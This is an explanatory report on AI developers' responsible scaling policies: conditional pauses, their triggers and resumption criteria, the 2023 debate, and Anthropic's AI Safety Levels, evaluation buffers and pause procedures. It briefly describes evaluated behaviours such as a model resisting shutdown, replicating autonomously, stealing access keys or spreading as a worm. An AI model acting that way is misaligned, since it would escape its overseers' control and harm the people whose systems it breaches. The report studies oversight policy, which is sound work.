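# Conditional pauses in responsible scaling policies and the criteria for ending them

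## What a responsible scaling policy is

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is an AI developer's published statement of which capabilities it can handle safely with its present safeguards, and at what point continuing would be too dangerous until those safeguards improve. The idea took shape in 2023, when METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, drew up the general framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first major developer to adopt one. Supporters have described an RSP as a conditional pause that begins only if a stated danger sign appears and ends only when the developer meets a stated standard. Safeguards include everything that keeps a dangerous capability from causing harm, from computer security and user monitoring to evidence of alignment, meaning evidence that a model will act as its developers intend. Texts from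 2023 mostly call these safeguards "protective measures".

### Scaling and dangerous capabilities

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines frontier models as general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their day. For years, "scaling" usually meant training a larger model on more data with more computing power, which was the main way to build a better one. RSPs use the word more broadly. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) includes algorithmic improvements, and METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) also counts plugins and tools, better prompting and better fine-tuning (further training that adjusts an existing model). The broader meaning matters because a developer can make a model more capable without starting another large training run.

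Scaling improves models overall at a fairly predictable rate, but nobody can predict when a particular skill will appear. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, gave this as the reason Anthropic, which he runs, wanted an RSP. He put the growth in available computing power at eightfold a year and asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which any new car might spontaneously acquire a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost.

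METR's main example of a dangerous capability is helping someone build a biological weapon. A person with enough expertise in biology could probably build one already. A future large language model could spread that expertise by taking a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail. Its developer would need to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get this help. The developer would also need security strong enough to prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), since a thief could run the model without the developer's restrictions.

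A developer that could not prevent misuse would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. One that could not prevent theft would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no further models with such capabilities until its security was sufficient. A developer that could prevent both could continue to offer the model. METR wanted this to be possible because the same knowledge of biology is likely to help medical research.

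METR's other worked example is "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability of an AI agent to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles without human help. METR's most extreme cases were models that might cause human extinction, or that might automate AI research and so speed up the arrival of models capable of causing it. Adequate safeguards for such models might depend on scientific advances that nobody could schedule, and METR accepted that an RSP might then commit a developer to an indefinite pause.

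### Capability evaluations and safety evaluations

Developers look for these abilities with evaluations. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, distinguished two kinds in his October 2023 essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something, such as replicate itself autonomously, if it were trying to. A safety evaluation tests under what circumstances the model would actually try to do something, such as convince people not to shut it down.

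If a model clearly cannot help build a weapon or survive on its own, its developer does not yet need to consider what the model is inclined to do. Early RSPs rely on capability evaluations for this reason. Once a model can do either, the developer must show that the safeguards hold or that the model will not try, which is harder.

Capability evaluations can underestimate a model because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal can look like inability. Anthropic therefore committed to testing its models with close to its best methods for drawing out their capabilities, including fine-tuning. It counted a model as dangerous if extra work could draw out dangerous capabilities for less than 1% of the original training cost.

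Hubinger thought that capability tests could be reliable with fine-tuning and careful engineering, but that nobody yet knew how to do robust safety evaluations. He was too confident about capability tests. Anthropic conceded in its policy that no one could place a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, and after a reader objected that new ways of eliciting abilities appear unpredictably, Hubinger agreed that he had probably put it too strongly. His claim about safety evaluations has held up better. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a similar distinction between risks from human misuse, which may be easier to evaluate, and risks from misaligned systems, where evaluation "may prove intractable".

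### The events of 2023

The year's debate about pausing began with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that would ensure that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute's website lists 31,810 signatures.

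The letter's demand was narrower than "pause AI" suggests, but the leading labs did not meet it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, explained that other research and products already on the market could continue, and that the computing power used in a training run could define "more powerful". The institute's staff, who had written the letter in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, acknowledged that the governance measures they hoped for would take longer than six months.

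RSPs arrived in September, in an order that can confuse. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September and METR's general proposal followed on the 26th, although Anthropic had built its policy "in the spirit of" the framework that METR was still developing. METR revised its text on 26 October. Readers had worried that it would seem to offer RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that held globally and reliably. The revised text states that METR expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient. (METR took its present name in December, when it separated from the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that had incubated it.)

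Governments took up the idea within weeks. On 27 October, several leading companies published safety policies at the request of the UK's Technology Secretary (UK government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). A government paper published the same day listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine emerging practices but required none of them. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, Amodei presented Anthropic's RSP as a prototype for regulation. The countries attending reached what ministers described to the UK Parliament as an initial, mutual understanding of frontier AI and its risks.

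### The definition and its five components

In METR's definition, an RSP specifies the level of AI capability that a developer "is prepared to handle safely with their current protective measures". It also specifies the conditions in which further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those measures improve. METR thought a good RSP should have five components:

- Limits: the developer names the observations about dangerous capabilities that would show, or strongly suggest, that it is unsafe to go on scaling.
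- Protections: it states which aspects of its present safeguards are necessary to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: it lays down procedures for catching early warning signs promptly, before a model reaches the limits.
- Response: it commits itself to pause further capability improvements if a model passes the limits and it cannot strengthen its safeguards quickly, and to treat any dangerous model with enough caution.
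- Accountability: it arranges for others to verify that it is keeping its commitments, for third parties to criticise them, and for any changes to happen openly and without haste.

The observation named under "limits" starts a pause, and this report calls it the trigger. The condition for ending the pause is less definite. METR says the developer waits until protective measures are "sufficiently improved", so the resumption criterion, the written standard for continuing, is only as exact as what the developer has written under "protections".

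METR hoped the design would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, provided the evaluations were accurate enough. The science was very new, and METR warned that nobody could be sure of building tests that would catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

Paul Christiano, who did much of the design of responsible scaling policies (RSPs), had doubts about the name. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he estimated that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold. He wrote that this would still leave a lot of risk, and that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it caused a 1% risk of extinction.

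### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic turned the framework into numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when they handle dangerous pathogens. The levels concern catastrophes only, which Anthropic defined as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. Each level pairs a set of capabilities with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures address the danger of merely possessing a model, which someone might steal or which might escape, and so they govern training. Deployment measures address the danger of letting people use it. Anthropic's table of September 2023 comes to this:

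| Level | Capabilities | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe: a language model from 2018, a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 (models of 2023) | Early signs of dangerous capabilities, too unreliable to be useful in practice | Tests for ASL-3 warning signs; security against opportunistic attackers | Current good practice, such as usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, and misuse detection |
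| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than without language models, or low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat and states can beat only at significant expense; tests for ASL-4 warning signs | Strong misuse prevention, including automated detection and internal controls; intensive attack by expert testers |
| ASL-4 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

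Anthropic classed Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2 and believed other companies' frontier models were likely ASL-2 too. An ASL-2 model might give out information about weapons, but that information is either available through a search engine or too unreliable to raise the danger significantly. Anthropic saw a real risk that the next generation of models would reach ASL-3.

A model could qualify for ASL-3 through either its autonomy or its potential for misuse, and Anthropic had defined the autonomy threshold more precisely. A model met that threshold if it succeeded on half of a listed set of tasks related to replicating and surviving without human help. The misuse threshold was a substantial increase in the risk of deliberate catastrophe over a baseline of search engines and textbooks, and Anthropic was still working out with biosecurity specialists how to measure that increase.

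Anthropic could still release a model that reached ASL-3. The threshold was based on what the model could do with its safety training removed, whereas the deployment test covered the product as users would encounter it. World-class experts would spend at least many dozens of hours on each subject trying to extract information from the product that significantly enabled a catastrophe, and Anthropic would deploy it only if they failed. Anthropic also promised to pause scaling whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to comply with the safeguards for the relevant level.

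Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before first training an ASL-3 model. Biosafety officers can write rules for pathogens that exist, but the higher ASLs refer to systems that nobody has built, and Anthropic compared writing rules for them to building an airplane while flying it. It guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the primary source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, might replicate and avoid shutdown in the real world, or might give a massive boost to a malicious AI programme. Amodei expected that a developer at that level would need an "affirmative case", a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe, based on a detailed understanding of its inner workings. Christiano approved of the early guidance but thought more clarity about ASL-4 would be a major improvement.

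Anthropic has since revised the scheme repeatedly. Hubinger later pointed to two ASL-4 thresholds, one for weapons and one for AI research, that the company tested Claude Opus 4 against before release. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with its notes on the ASLs in an appendix.

### Who wrote the texts, and their interests

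METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content of RSPs, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Beth Barnes led METR, which noted that opinion within the organisation varied and referred readers to her and Christiano for their own views on regulation and pauses. At Anthropic, Amodei devised the ASL system and wrote several drafts from scratch. By his account, he spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, while a co-founder spent half of theirs. METR advised the company throughout. It also specialised in the kind of evaluation that RSPs require, so it had a modest institutional stake in the idea.

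Several people who later defended RSPs in public had closer ties. Hubinger disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

Christiano sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as an independent body of five trustees. Anthropic's board has to consult the trust before changing the RSP. Trustees hold no financial stake in the company, according to Amodei. Christiano did not mention his seat in his October essay on RSPs. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* notes that he gave it up in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

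## How a conditional pause differs from an immediate one

A developer that commits to a conditional pause specifies which signs of danger will make it halt training or deployment, and what will end the halt, before it knows whether or when those signs will appear. An unconditional pause begins now or on a fixed date, regardless of what current models can do.

An "unconditional" pause starts without a condition but can still have one for ending. The open letter of March 2023 named a minimum length of six months, but Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute that published it, read it as requiring more. In a reply under *RSPs are pauses done right*, he wrote that nobody should lift the pause until someone had affirmatively demonstrated that the risk was gone.

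A permanent stop has no criterion for resuming. In a delayed release, the developer holds back a finished model for reasons of its own and may train a stronger one in the meantime. A halt to deployment can be a conditional pause, but only if the developer announced beforehand what would start and end it.

| Kind of halt | What starts it | What ends it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | A danger sign named in advance | A standard named in advance | Work on safeguards, and on models below the danger level |
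| Unconditional pause | A decision or a date | A date, a standard, or both | Anything outside the demand; in the 2023 letter, work on systems no more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Permanent stop | A decision or a danger sign | Nothing | Whatever the ban does not cover |
| Delayed release | The developer's judgement | The developer's judgement | Usually the training of the next model |

Some proposals fall between a conditional pause and an immediate one. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's survey of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, discusses a "surgical" pause, in which the leading labs choose when to pause and spend their lead over competitors on safety. A single leading lab could in theory do this. Like a conditional pause, a surgical pause starts late, but its timing depends on judgment rather than a published test.

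### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger wrote his essay to persuade people who were campaigning for a pause that they should campaign for RSPs instead. His argument in *RSPs are pauses done right* has three premises:

1. Anyone who wants a pause, as opposed to a stop, presumably has some condition in mind for ending it.
2. Developers and governments can write that condition into an RSP.
3. They are likelier to adopt a concrete, conditional demand than a general call to pause.

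In his account of how things might go well, companies first adopt RSPs and governments then turn them into hard regulation, so he did not mean that campaigners should leave governments alone.

Most of the people who answered him had a condition for ending the pause in mind, but not one that a test could check. One commenter would resume once scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build very capable AI without a large risk of extinction, but added that nobody could yet turn this into a benchmark. Another, Greg Colbourn, thought labs should stop building bigger systems and work out later whether, when and how to restart.

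Another reply questioned whether to demand exact criteria at all. Its writer feared that researchers under pressure to produce numbers would measure whatever was easy to measure and mistake the result for understanding. The writer gave the example of neuroscientists, who can measure reaction times and electrical activity in the brain and publish many papers relating the two to "attention", but admit in private that they have little idea what attention is.

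Hubinger answered that he had asked for exact tests only of what models can do. He had deliberately left open what would show that a model capable of takeover was safe, and he thought any hopeful scenario had to assume that someone solves an unsolved problem. That is a fair defence, but it weakens his complaint that pause advocacy is "nebulous", because his own proposal also doesn't specify what would show that such a model was safe.

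A company's policy can include a condition that nobody knows how to measure, either by naming a procedure in place of a test or by explicitly leaving the test blank. One critic suggested that a developer might resume only when at least two of three named outside researchers agreed that an evaluation of the model was good enough. Hubinger preferred the blank because he expected that developers could easily game any test of understanding written in 2023.

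Aguirre worried about who would judge whether a developer had met the condition for resuming. A company that pauses "until" it believes things are safe faces the same competitive pressure that drives scaling, which discourages pausing and encourages ending a pause early. He wanted developers to demonstrate safety to an outside body before they proceeded. An RSP could therefore copy an advocate's resumption condition word for word and the condition would still lose much of its force, because the company would now decide for itself whether it had met it.

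The argument also leaves open when a pause should start. A good resumption criterion is of little use to someone who wants a pause today if the policy's trigger may be years away. Hubinger could reply that an RSP can have any trigger, including one that current models have already passed. Colbourn was willing to accept an RSP on those terms because he believed AI had already crossed the line where development should stop. An immediate pause would then be one kind of RSP, so the argument formally holds. But this doesn't resolve the underlying disagreement about how dangerous current models are, and under a voluntary policy the developer chooses the trigger.

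### Whether a conditional demand is easier to win

Hubinger's reasons for expecting RSPs to succeed were mostly political. The strictest conditions apply to future models, and he argued that companies and governments give up possible future value more readily than value they already have. Restrictions tied to specific dangerous abilities are also easier to justify, and they need not antagonise people who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous, since on that view the restrictions would never apply. He thought early successes bring influence for later ones, as they do for presidents dealing with Congress. And if 80% of companies have accepted a standard, governments know to require it of the rest.

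Readers of *RSPs are pauses done right* disputed the contrast between concrete and vague proposals. A demand to train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months is very specific by the standards of policy proposals. When Hubinger said that nobody was willing to defend the six-month proposal, a commenter defended it. Hubinger asked how much longer than six months the pause should last, and the commenter conceded that the criteria for ending a moratorium might well resemble RSPs, but wanted the moratorium in place until there were RSPs that the world could accept. Another commenter pointed out that people can act on a demand even if it is unlikely to succeed, by protesting and writing to their representatives.

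General demands can also influence governments a little. The Future of Life Institute reported that UNESCO had used the institute's letter to urge member states to work faster on AI ethics. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted an appeal for the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (Willison, 2026). The sentence he quoted includes no trigger or resumption criterion. These examples show that people can unite behind a general demand before they agree on thresholds, though none of them amounts to a pause.

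Hubinger was right that companies would be receptive. Only Anthropic had an RSP when he wrote, but several other developers later made similar commitments, partly because an RSP requires little at the outset. On a podcast on 6 October 2023, Amodei called an outright pause an extreme position that did not make much sense to him, though he had some sympathy with it. He said that an RSP slows a developer down only where "absolutely necessary".

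But if companies sign because the sacrifice lies in the future, they will feel differently once keeping the promise means giving up something valuable right away. Their readiness to sign is therefore poor evidence that they will keep their word, and Hubinger's political case depends on governments making the promise binding before then.

He sympathised with those who want a full stop but thought it not yet realistic. He argued that even a full stop would best come about through RSPs, "just with RSP thresholds that are essentially impossible to meet." A government could do this by requiring a proof of safety that no one knows how to give. Development would then halt at the trigger until someone learned how to give one.

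A company has little reason to voluntarily accept a criterion that it does not already expect to meet. One critic proposed asking each lab to accept such a criterion as a test. If none would, the critic argued, RSPs would amount to a way of avoiding pauses. People who want a permanent stop would also be less than candid if they used such a criterion to present it as temporary, and legislators might reasonably feel misled when they found out.

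### Karnofsky's preferred pause and his compromise

In an essay the same month, Holden Karnofsky wrote that he favoured a pause and that the world would pause at once if everyone shared his views. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced systems fairly soon on the current path. He also saw a more than 10% chance of transformative AI within a few years, which he thought was too little time to prepare.

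His ideal pause was far broader than a halt to large training runs. Governments around the world would stop general improvements in AI capabilities, the algorithmic research that could contribute to them, and the production of the chips most useful for large-scale training. The pause would end when it was clear how to move forward some distance with negligible catastrophic risk, and resume before developers went any further. He thought the right course might be decades of pauses separated by small steps.

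So Karnofsky's ideal pause was unconditional at the start and conditional from then on. He wanted to start at once because researchers could already learn a lot from the models of 2023, and he could not rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce a catastrophically dangerous one. He also thought the world was far from ready for even early models that dangerous, and that information security in particular would take a long time to fix. Better techniques for using an existing model could also make it more dangerous, so a model that was only promising when it was stolen might later become a threat.

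What held him back from campaigning for this was fear of getting a bad version of it:

- Some countries might pause while others did not, and researchers would move.
- A temporary ban might cover large training runs but not algorithms or chips. When it ended, progress could be much faster than if there had been no ban.
- Rules with many loopholes would depend on honour. The people most worried about risk would leave AI development, and the least worried would race ahead.
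- Governments might regulate the wrong thing, such as deployment but not training, with much the same result.

He thought some partial pauses could be good. He believed that a US law freezing training runs at about the current scale until science could bound the risks would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first and no international agreement. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty and the next administration would probably overturn it. He held both opinions with low confidence.

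He offered RSPs as a compromise. He argued that people who found the risks far-fetched, people who expected safeguards to keep up, and people who thought the risks were real but small compared with the danger of America losing its lead could all agree that certain findings would justify a pause. People who agree to that can still believe that other findings would justify one too. He thought the most valuable step was getting people to accept that the world must prepare for a pause.

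Karnofsky called RSPs a "robustly good compromise" with people whose views differed from his. This is a good argument about coalitions, but, as a critic objected, it holds only for people who are more optimistic than he is. People who want an immediate pause get nothing now, and would get one later only if the policy's trigger worked.

### Christiano on regulation

Paul Christiano wrote in his October essay that, in an ideal world, the safest course would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. He thought it defensible to continue because the current risk was low, provided that a developer had a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to danger. He thought a lasting global pause that included hardware would reduce risk more than RSPs, though it would be politically difficult and costly. He was less sure about a pause on training in the West alone, because chips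 would accumulate in the meantime, allowing faster catch-up growth afterwards, and development might move to places with laxer rules.

He thought voluntary policies were no substitute for law because not every developer would adopt one, oversight would be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than companies would choose for themselves. He supported RSPs partly because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had significant reservations if he had thought they would make it less likely.

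Christiano's estimate that very good responsible scaling policies could cut risk tenfold assumed international coordination to regulate AI, as he explained when a reader called the figure "wild". The reader had guessed that a strong international treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%, because alignment might be too hard for a few years' delay to help. Christiano thought a long pause with vastly more effort on safety could achieve much more. He also said he did not know whether a conditional pause would be feasible, even once there was evidence of danger. Because the tenfold figure describes an internationally enforced regime, it would be wrong to quote it in support of one company's policy.

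### Danger before the trigger

A conditional pause does not protect against a model that becomes dangerous before its developer notices. One commenter shared Hubinger's intuition that the next generation of models was unlikely to threaten human survival, but would not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1%, or 80 million expected deaths, for each tenfold increase in computing power.

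Hubinger replied that he would be very surprised if the next generation of models posed a substantial risk of extinction. If it did, he said, it would mostly be too late already, because no adequate regulation could be ready in time. For later generations, he recommended testing models during training and limiting how far a developer could scale beyond the last model it had shown to be safe. This works only if abilities grow at least somewhat smoothly, and he accepted that it might fail if they jumped very abruptly.

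The next generation did arrive without such a disaster, but one safe generation is very weak evidence against a 1% risk. Christiano estimated a probability well over 90% that Anthropic's first threshold would be reached before an irreversible catastrophe. He still saw a small but non-negligible risk below that threshold, and would have voted for a lower one or stricter safeguards. The objection that a catastrophe could come before the threshold has more support among defenders of RSPs than any other, since Karnofsky's case for pausing at once is based on much the same fear.

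### The burden of proof

Critics complained that RSPs reverse the burden of proof used in many dangerous industries, where a company has to show that its product is safe before it may proceed. Under an RSP, a developer may continue until a test shows danger, so the people who want it to stop have to supply the evidence. One critic feared that governments would copy this arrangement into law, and asked METR to state publicly that the burden of proof should fall on developers.

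Christiano answered that nobody can move the burden of proof "by fiat". He said that anyone who wants governments to act has to persuade them, and he did not think the possibility of unknown dangers alone would be enough. He argued that RSPs help because a company that says exactly what it will do gives outsiders something specific to criticize. Another participant agreed that putting the burden on developers was safer and probably right, but said that building a larger model may be the only way to get evidence that it is safe.

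Christiano's reply explains why the burden of proof lies where it does but doesn't show that it should stay there. A well-written RSP does shift the burden at the trigger, by requiring the developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before continuing. The critics object to the period before the trigger, when the developer may proceed as long as tests haven't found danger. How serious this problem is depends on how early the trigger comes and how good the tests are, and the developer knows more about both than anyone else.

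### Whether RSPs weaken the case for law

Some campaigners thought RSPs did harm simply by existing, because politicians might take them for a solution. One critic argued that if respected safety researchers kept calling a moratorium unrealistic, they would help make it so. Others accused supporters of endorsing RSPs loudly while saying only in private that all progress towards human-level AI should stop. Karnofsky's and Christiano's essays partly answered that charge, since both men said publicly that they would prefer something stricter.

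Karnofsky accepted that governments might settle for RSPs, but he thought the risk was fairly small. If there was political support for rules tougher than companies wanted, he expected legislators to treat industry standards as a minimum. Without that support, standards that included conditional pauses would be a real gain. He also disliked opposing an improvement on the grounds that people might mistake it for a full solution.

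His reasoning leaves out how campaigners and policy staff spend their limited time. A critic looking back on 2024 and 2025 complained that too many of them had worked on evaluations and company policies instead of talking directly to policymakers about slowing AI down. We can't know whether direct lobbying would have done better. But Hubinger, Karnofsky and Christiano all justified voluntary RSPs partly as a step towards law, so the lack of strong law counts against the plan even if RSPs did not cause it.

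### The review of early 2025

A reviewer judged Hubinger's essay in roughly this way a little over a year after its publication, during the annual review in which members of the forum LessWrong reassess older posts. The reviewer was very probably Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The organisers praised his many contributions to that round in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*.

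The reviewer found the post mostly reasonable but thought its title was wrong for voluntary RSPs, because companies were unlikely to pause unilaterally for as long as it took to reach a broadly reasonable level of safety. If "(international) regulation" enforced the policies, the title "could be roughly right". The reviewer still thought purely voluntary RSPs were useful, as long as a company was open about when it would go ahead despite being unable to reach that level.

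Events had also made the plan look worse. The reviewer thought it unlikely that 80% of companies would have a reasonable RSP if powerful AI came soon, and noted that even Anthropic had not yet added its ASL-4 requirements. The reviewer also doubted that American companies would face durable regulation, even if most of them adopted good policies. The EU's AI Act came closest, but the reviewer thought the EU might have too little leverage over technology companies for it to last.

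Hubinger objected that he had stressed regulation "about as strongly as is possible", since government action was the second step of his plan. The reviewer rightly agreed that the post emphasised it strongly, but still criticised the title. More people saw the title than read the plan, and a reader who knew only the title would have thought that a company's RSP was already a pause done right, when by Hubinger's own account it was the first step towards one.

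### A pause that never happens

A developer whose safeguards are always ready in time never has to pause, and defenders of RSPs regard this as the intended result. Christiano wrote that the goal is to avoid ever ending up in a pause, and another defender argued that the threat of a pause gives the developer a reason to build its safeguards early. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that he could not imagine Anthropic wanting to continue and being unable to, because it could meet its listed security requirements and then proceed. He granted that the commitments were costly but did not think this made them a pause.

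Suppose a developer promises not to train beyond a certain level of biological capability until criminals would be unlikely to steal its model. The model reaches that level in June, and training continues without a break. The training schedule would look the same in any of three cases. The company may have hired security staff a year early because it feared the cost of a halt, and professional attackers may have tried and failed to break in during May. The standard may have listed only measures that the company was going to buy anyway. Or the company may have relaxed the standard in May.

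Only a company that prepared early can claim success, and only if its standard was high enough for the danger. Outsiders can distinguish it from the others if it set the standard well in advance, kept it unchanged (which is hard to check when the wording is loose) and took a test it might have failed. It also helps to know whether anyone expected the company to have trouble meeting the standard. In the autumn of 2023, a prediction market gave a 35% chance that Anthropic's security commitments would make it pause for at least a month, so traders evidently thought the commitments could force a pause. A critic who had called the commitments weak said the figure had shifted their view somewhat.

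A developer's record of never having paused becomes less reassuring as its models become more capable. A company can plan for better computer security, which largely takes money, staff and time, but nobody can plan the scientific advances that might be needed to show that a model capable of takeover is safe. A developer that passed that point on schedule would either have been extraordinarily lucky or have set itself a standard that did not require those advances.

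## How Anthropic's 2023 policy started and ended a pause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy set out a procedure for pausing that an outsider could follow, from the first warning to the restart of training. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the British government's ideas on the subject, called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The main test came in May 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards. By then the company had reworded both the promise to pause and the standard for ending a pause.

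### When Anthropic tested its models

Anthropic promised to test for the next level's dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is a measure of training scale that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a new method halves the computing power needed to reach a given ability, a run that uses it counts double. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through the model's performance, for example its error in predicting text it had not seen in training.

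Anthropic would also test its models every three months, however little effective compute had grown, to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools. Staff could start with a quick test, such as a multiple-choice one, and run slower tests only if the model did well. A partly trained model can look weaker than it is, so Anthropic promised to fine-tune such models before testing them. Before each training run, it would also forecast whether the model was likely to reach the next level. These forecasts were for executives and the board and did not commit the company to any action.

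The autonomy test had the most exact trigger. Anthropic listed five tasks as placeholders, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. In one, the model had to build a copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a worm that would spread a language model agent to poorly protected machines. The model got ten tries at each task, with a budget of about $1,000 a try, and a single success counted as a pass. Anthropic reasoned that if a model succeeds one time in ten, someone can probably improve it until it succeeds far more often. The warning triggered if the model passed at least three of the five tasks.

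Unlike the autonomy test, the misuse test had no numerical threshold. Anthropic planned to identify, for each field, who might attempt an attack, which abilities would help them most, and what measurable signs would show that a model had those abilities or would gain them with further scaling. It published no results at the time, so in September 2023 outsiders could see what would trigger a pause for autonomy but not for weapons, the trigger that mattered in 2025.

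### The safety buffer

Testing takes time, and a model can become dangerous between tests. Anthropic therefore tried to set its tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would start to worry about a model.

If concern begins at effective compute T, the warning triggers at T/6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below T/6 and gets no warning. The next test comes after a fourfold rise, at no more than 4T/6, so the warning triggers while the model is still a third below the level of concern. Training could continue during the test, as long as effective compute grew by no more than another 50%.

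If the tests are less sensitive than Anthropic thinks and the true buffer is only 3x, the warning triggers at T/3. A model tested just below that point triggers no warning and can reach 4T/3, a third above the level of concern, before the next test. The scheme works only if the true buffer is larger than the 4x interval between tests. If the buffer is exactly 4x, the next test could come as late as T itself, leaving no time to carry it out.

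In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that its evaluations in one domain were "not explicitly designed" to establish a 6x buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while abilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, and that may well have been right for the models of 2024. The 6x figure was a design target, but readers of the 2023 policy could easily have mistaken it for a property of the tests.

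The same review listed other lapses. Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days late, which hardly matters. It had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, though the old wording arguably required an update. Some evaluations had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. This was the most serious of the three lapses because failing to draw out a model's abilities, like leaving too small a buffer, makes a warning come too late. Anthropic believed the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low, and it deserves credit for publishing the list.

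### What followed a warning

Version 1.0 had a numbered response for each situation that a warning might reveal:

| Branch | Situation | What stops | What allows work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The next level's containment measures are ready | Training, until the measures are active | Activating them |
| 2 | The measures are not ready | Training, while Anthropic analyses the risk | The outcome of the analysis, under 2a to 2c |
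| 2a | The test was too cautious, and the model is not close to the next level | Training | New tests and an updated policy |
| 2b | The model is close to the next level | Training | A definition of the next level, with its containment measures in place |
| 2c | The model passed the next level during training | Access to the weights, immediately | Not stated; executives decide whether to delete the weights, then Anthropic investigates and revises the policy |
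| 2d | A deployed model proves more capable than tests had shown | Deployment to new customers | Not stated; existing customers keep access, with extra safeguards in an emergency |

Anthropic could end a pause by improving its safeguards (branch 2b) or by finding that the warning was false (branch 2a). Branch 2a required no new safeguards. Anthropic only had to conclude that its test had triggered more than 6x below the level of concern, confirm that the model was not close to the next level, and write better tests.

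The policy needed a provision like branch 2a because tests that trigger early will sometimes trigger too early, and a company that couldn't correct a bad test would have a reason to avoid sensitive ones. As a check on this branch, Anthropic had to add the new tests to the policy before training continued, and the board had to approve the change. The public could then read the new version. But no outsider had to agree that the old test was wrong, and Anthropic would be making that judgement while waiting to resume training. Finding fault with a test could also be much quicker than building new security, so a company in a hurry would try that first.

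Branch 2b applied only to containment measures. Anthropic could resume training once these were in place and finish the deployment measures later, so the end of a training pause did not mean that the new model was safe to release.

Anthropic did not say when training could resume under branch 2c. Its general promise not to train beyond its containment measures suggests the same standard as in 2b, although by then the buffer would already have failed. Branch 2d has a related weakness. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a deployed model, "given the safety buffer", but if staff discover that they have underestimated a deployed model, the buffer was smaller than they believed and offers little reassurance.

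### The ASL-3 measures

ASL-3 was the only higher level with safeguards that Anthropic had written down in 2023, so it was the only resumption standard that anyone could read in advance. Under branch 2b, Anthropic needed to have the following in place before it continued training:

- Security that made theft of the weights unlikely by non-state attackers, and expensive even for states. Non-state attackers included criminal hackers, terrorists and industrial spies, but not the ten or so groups with resources on the scale of a state's.
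- Internal compartments, so that only staff who needed to know about training techniques and model settings could learn them.
- A definition of ASL-4 capabilities, with tests for their warning signs.

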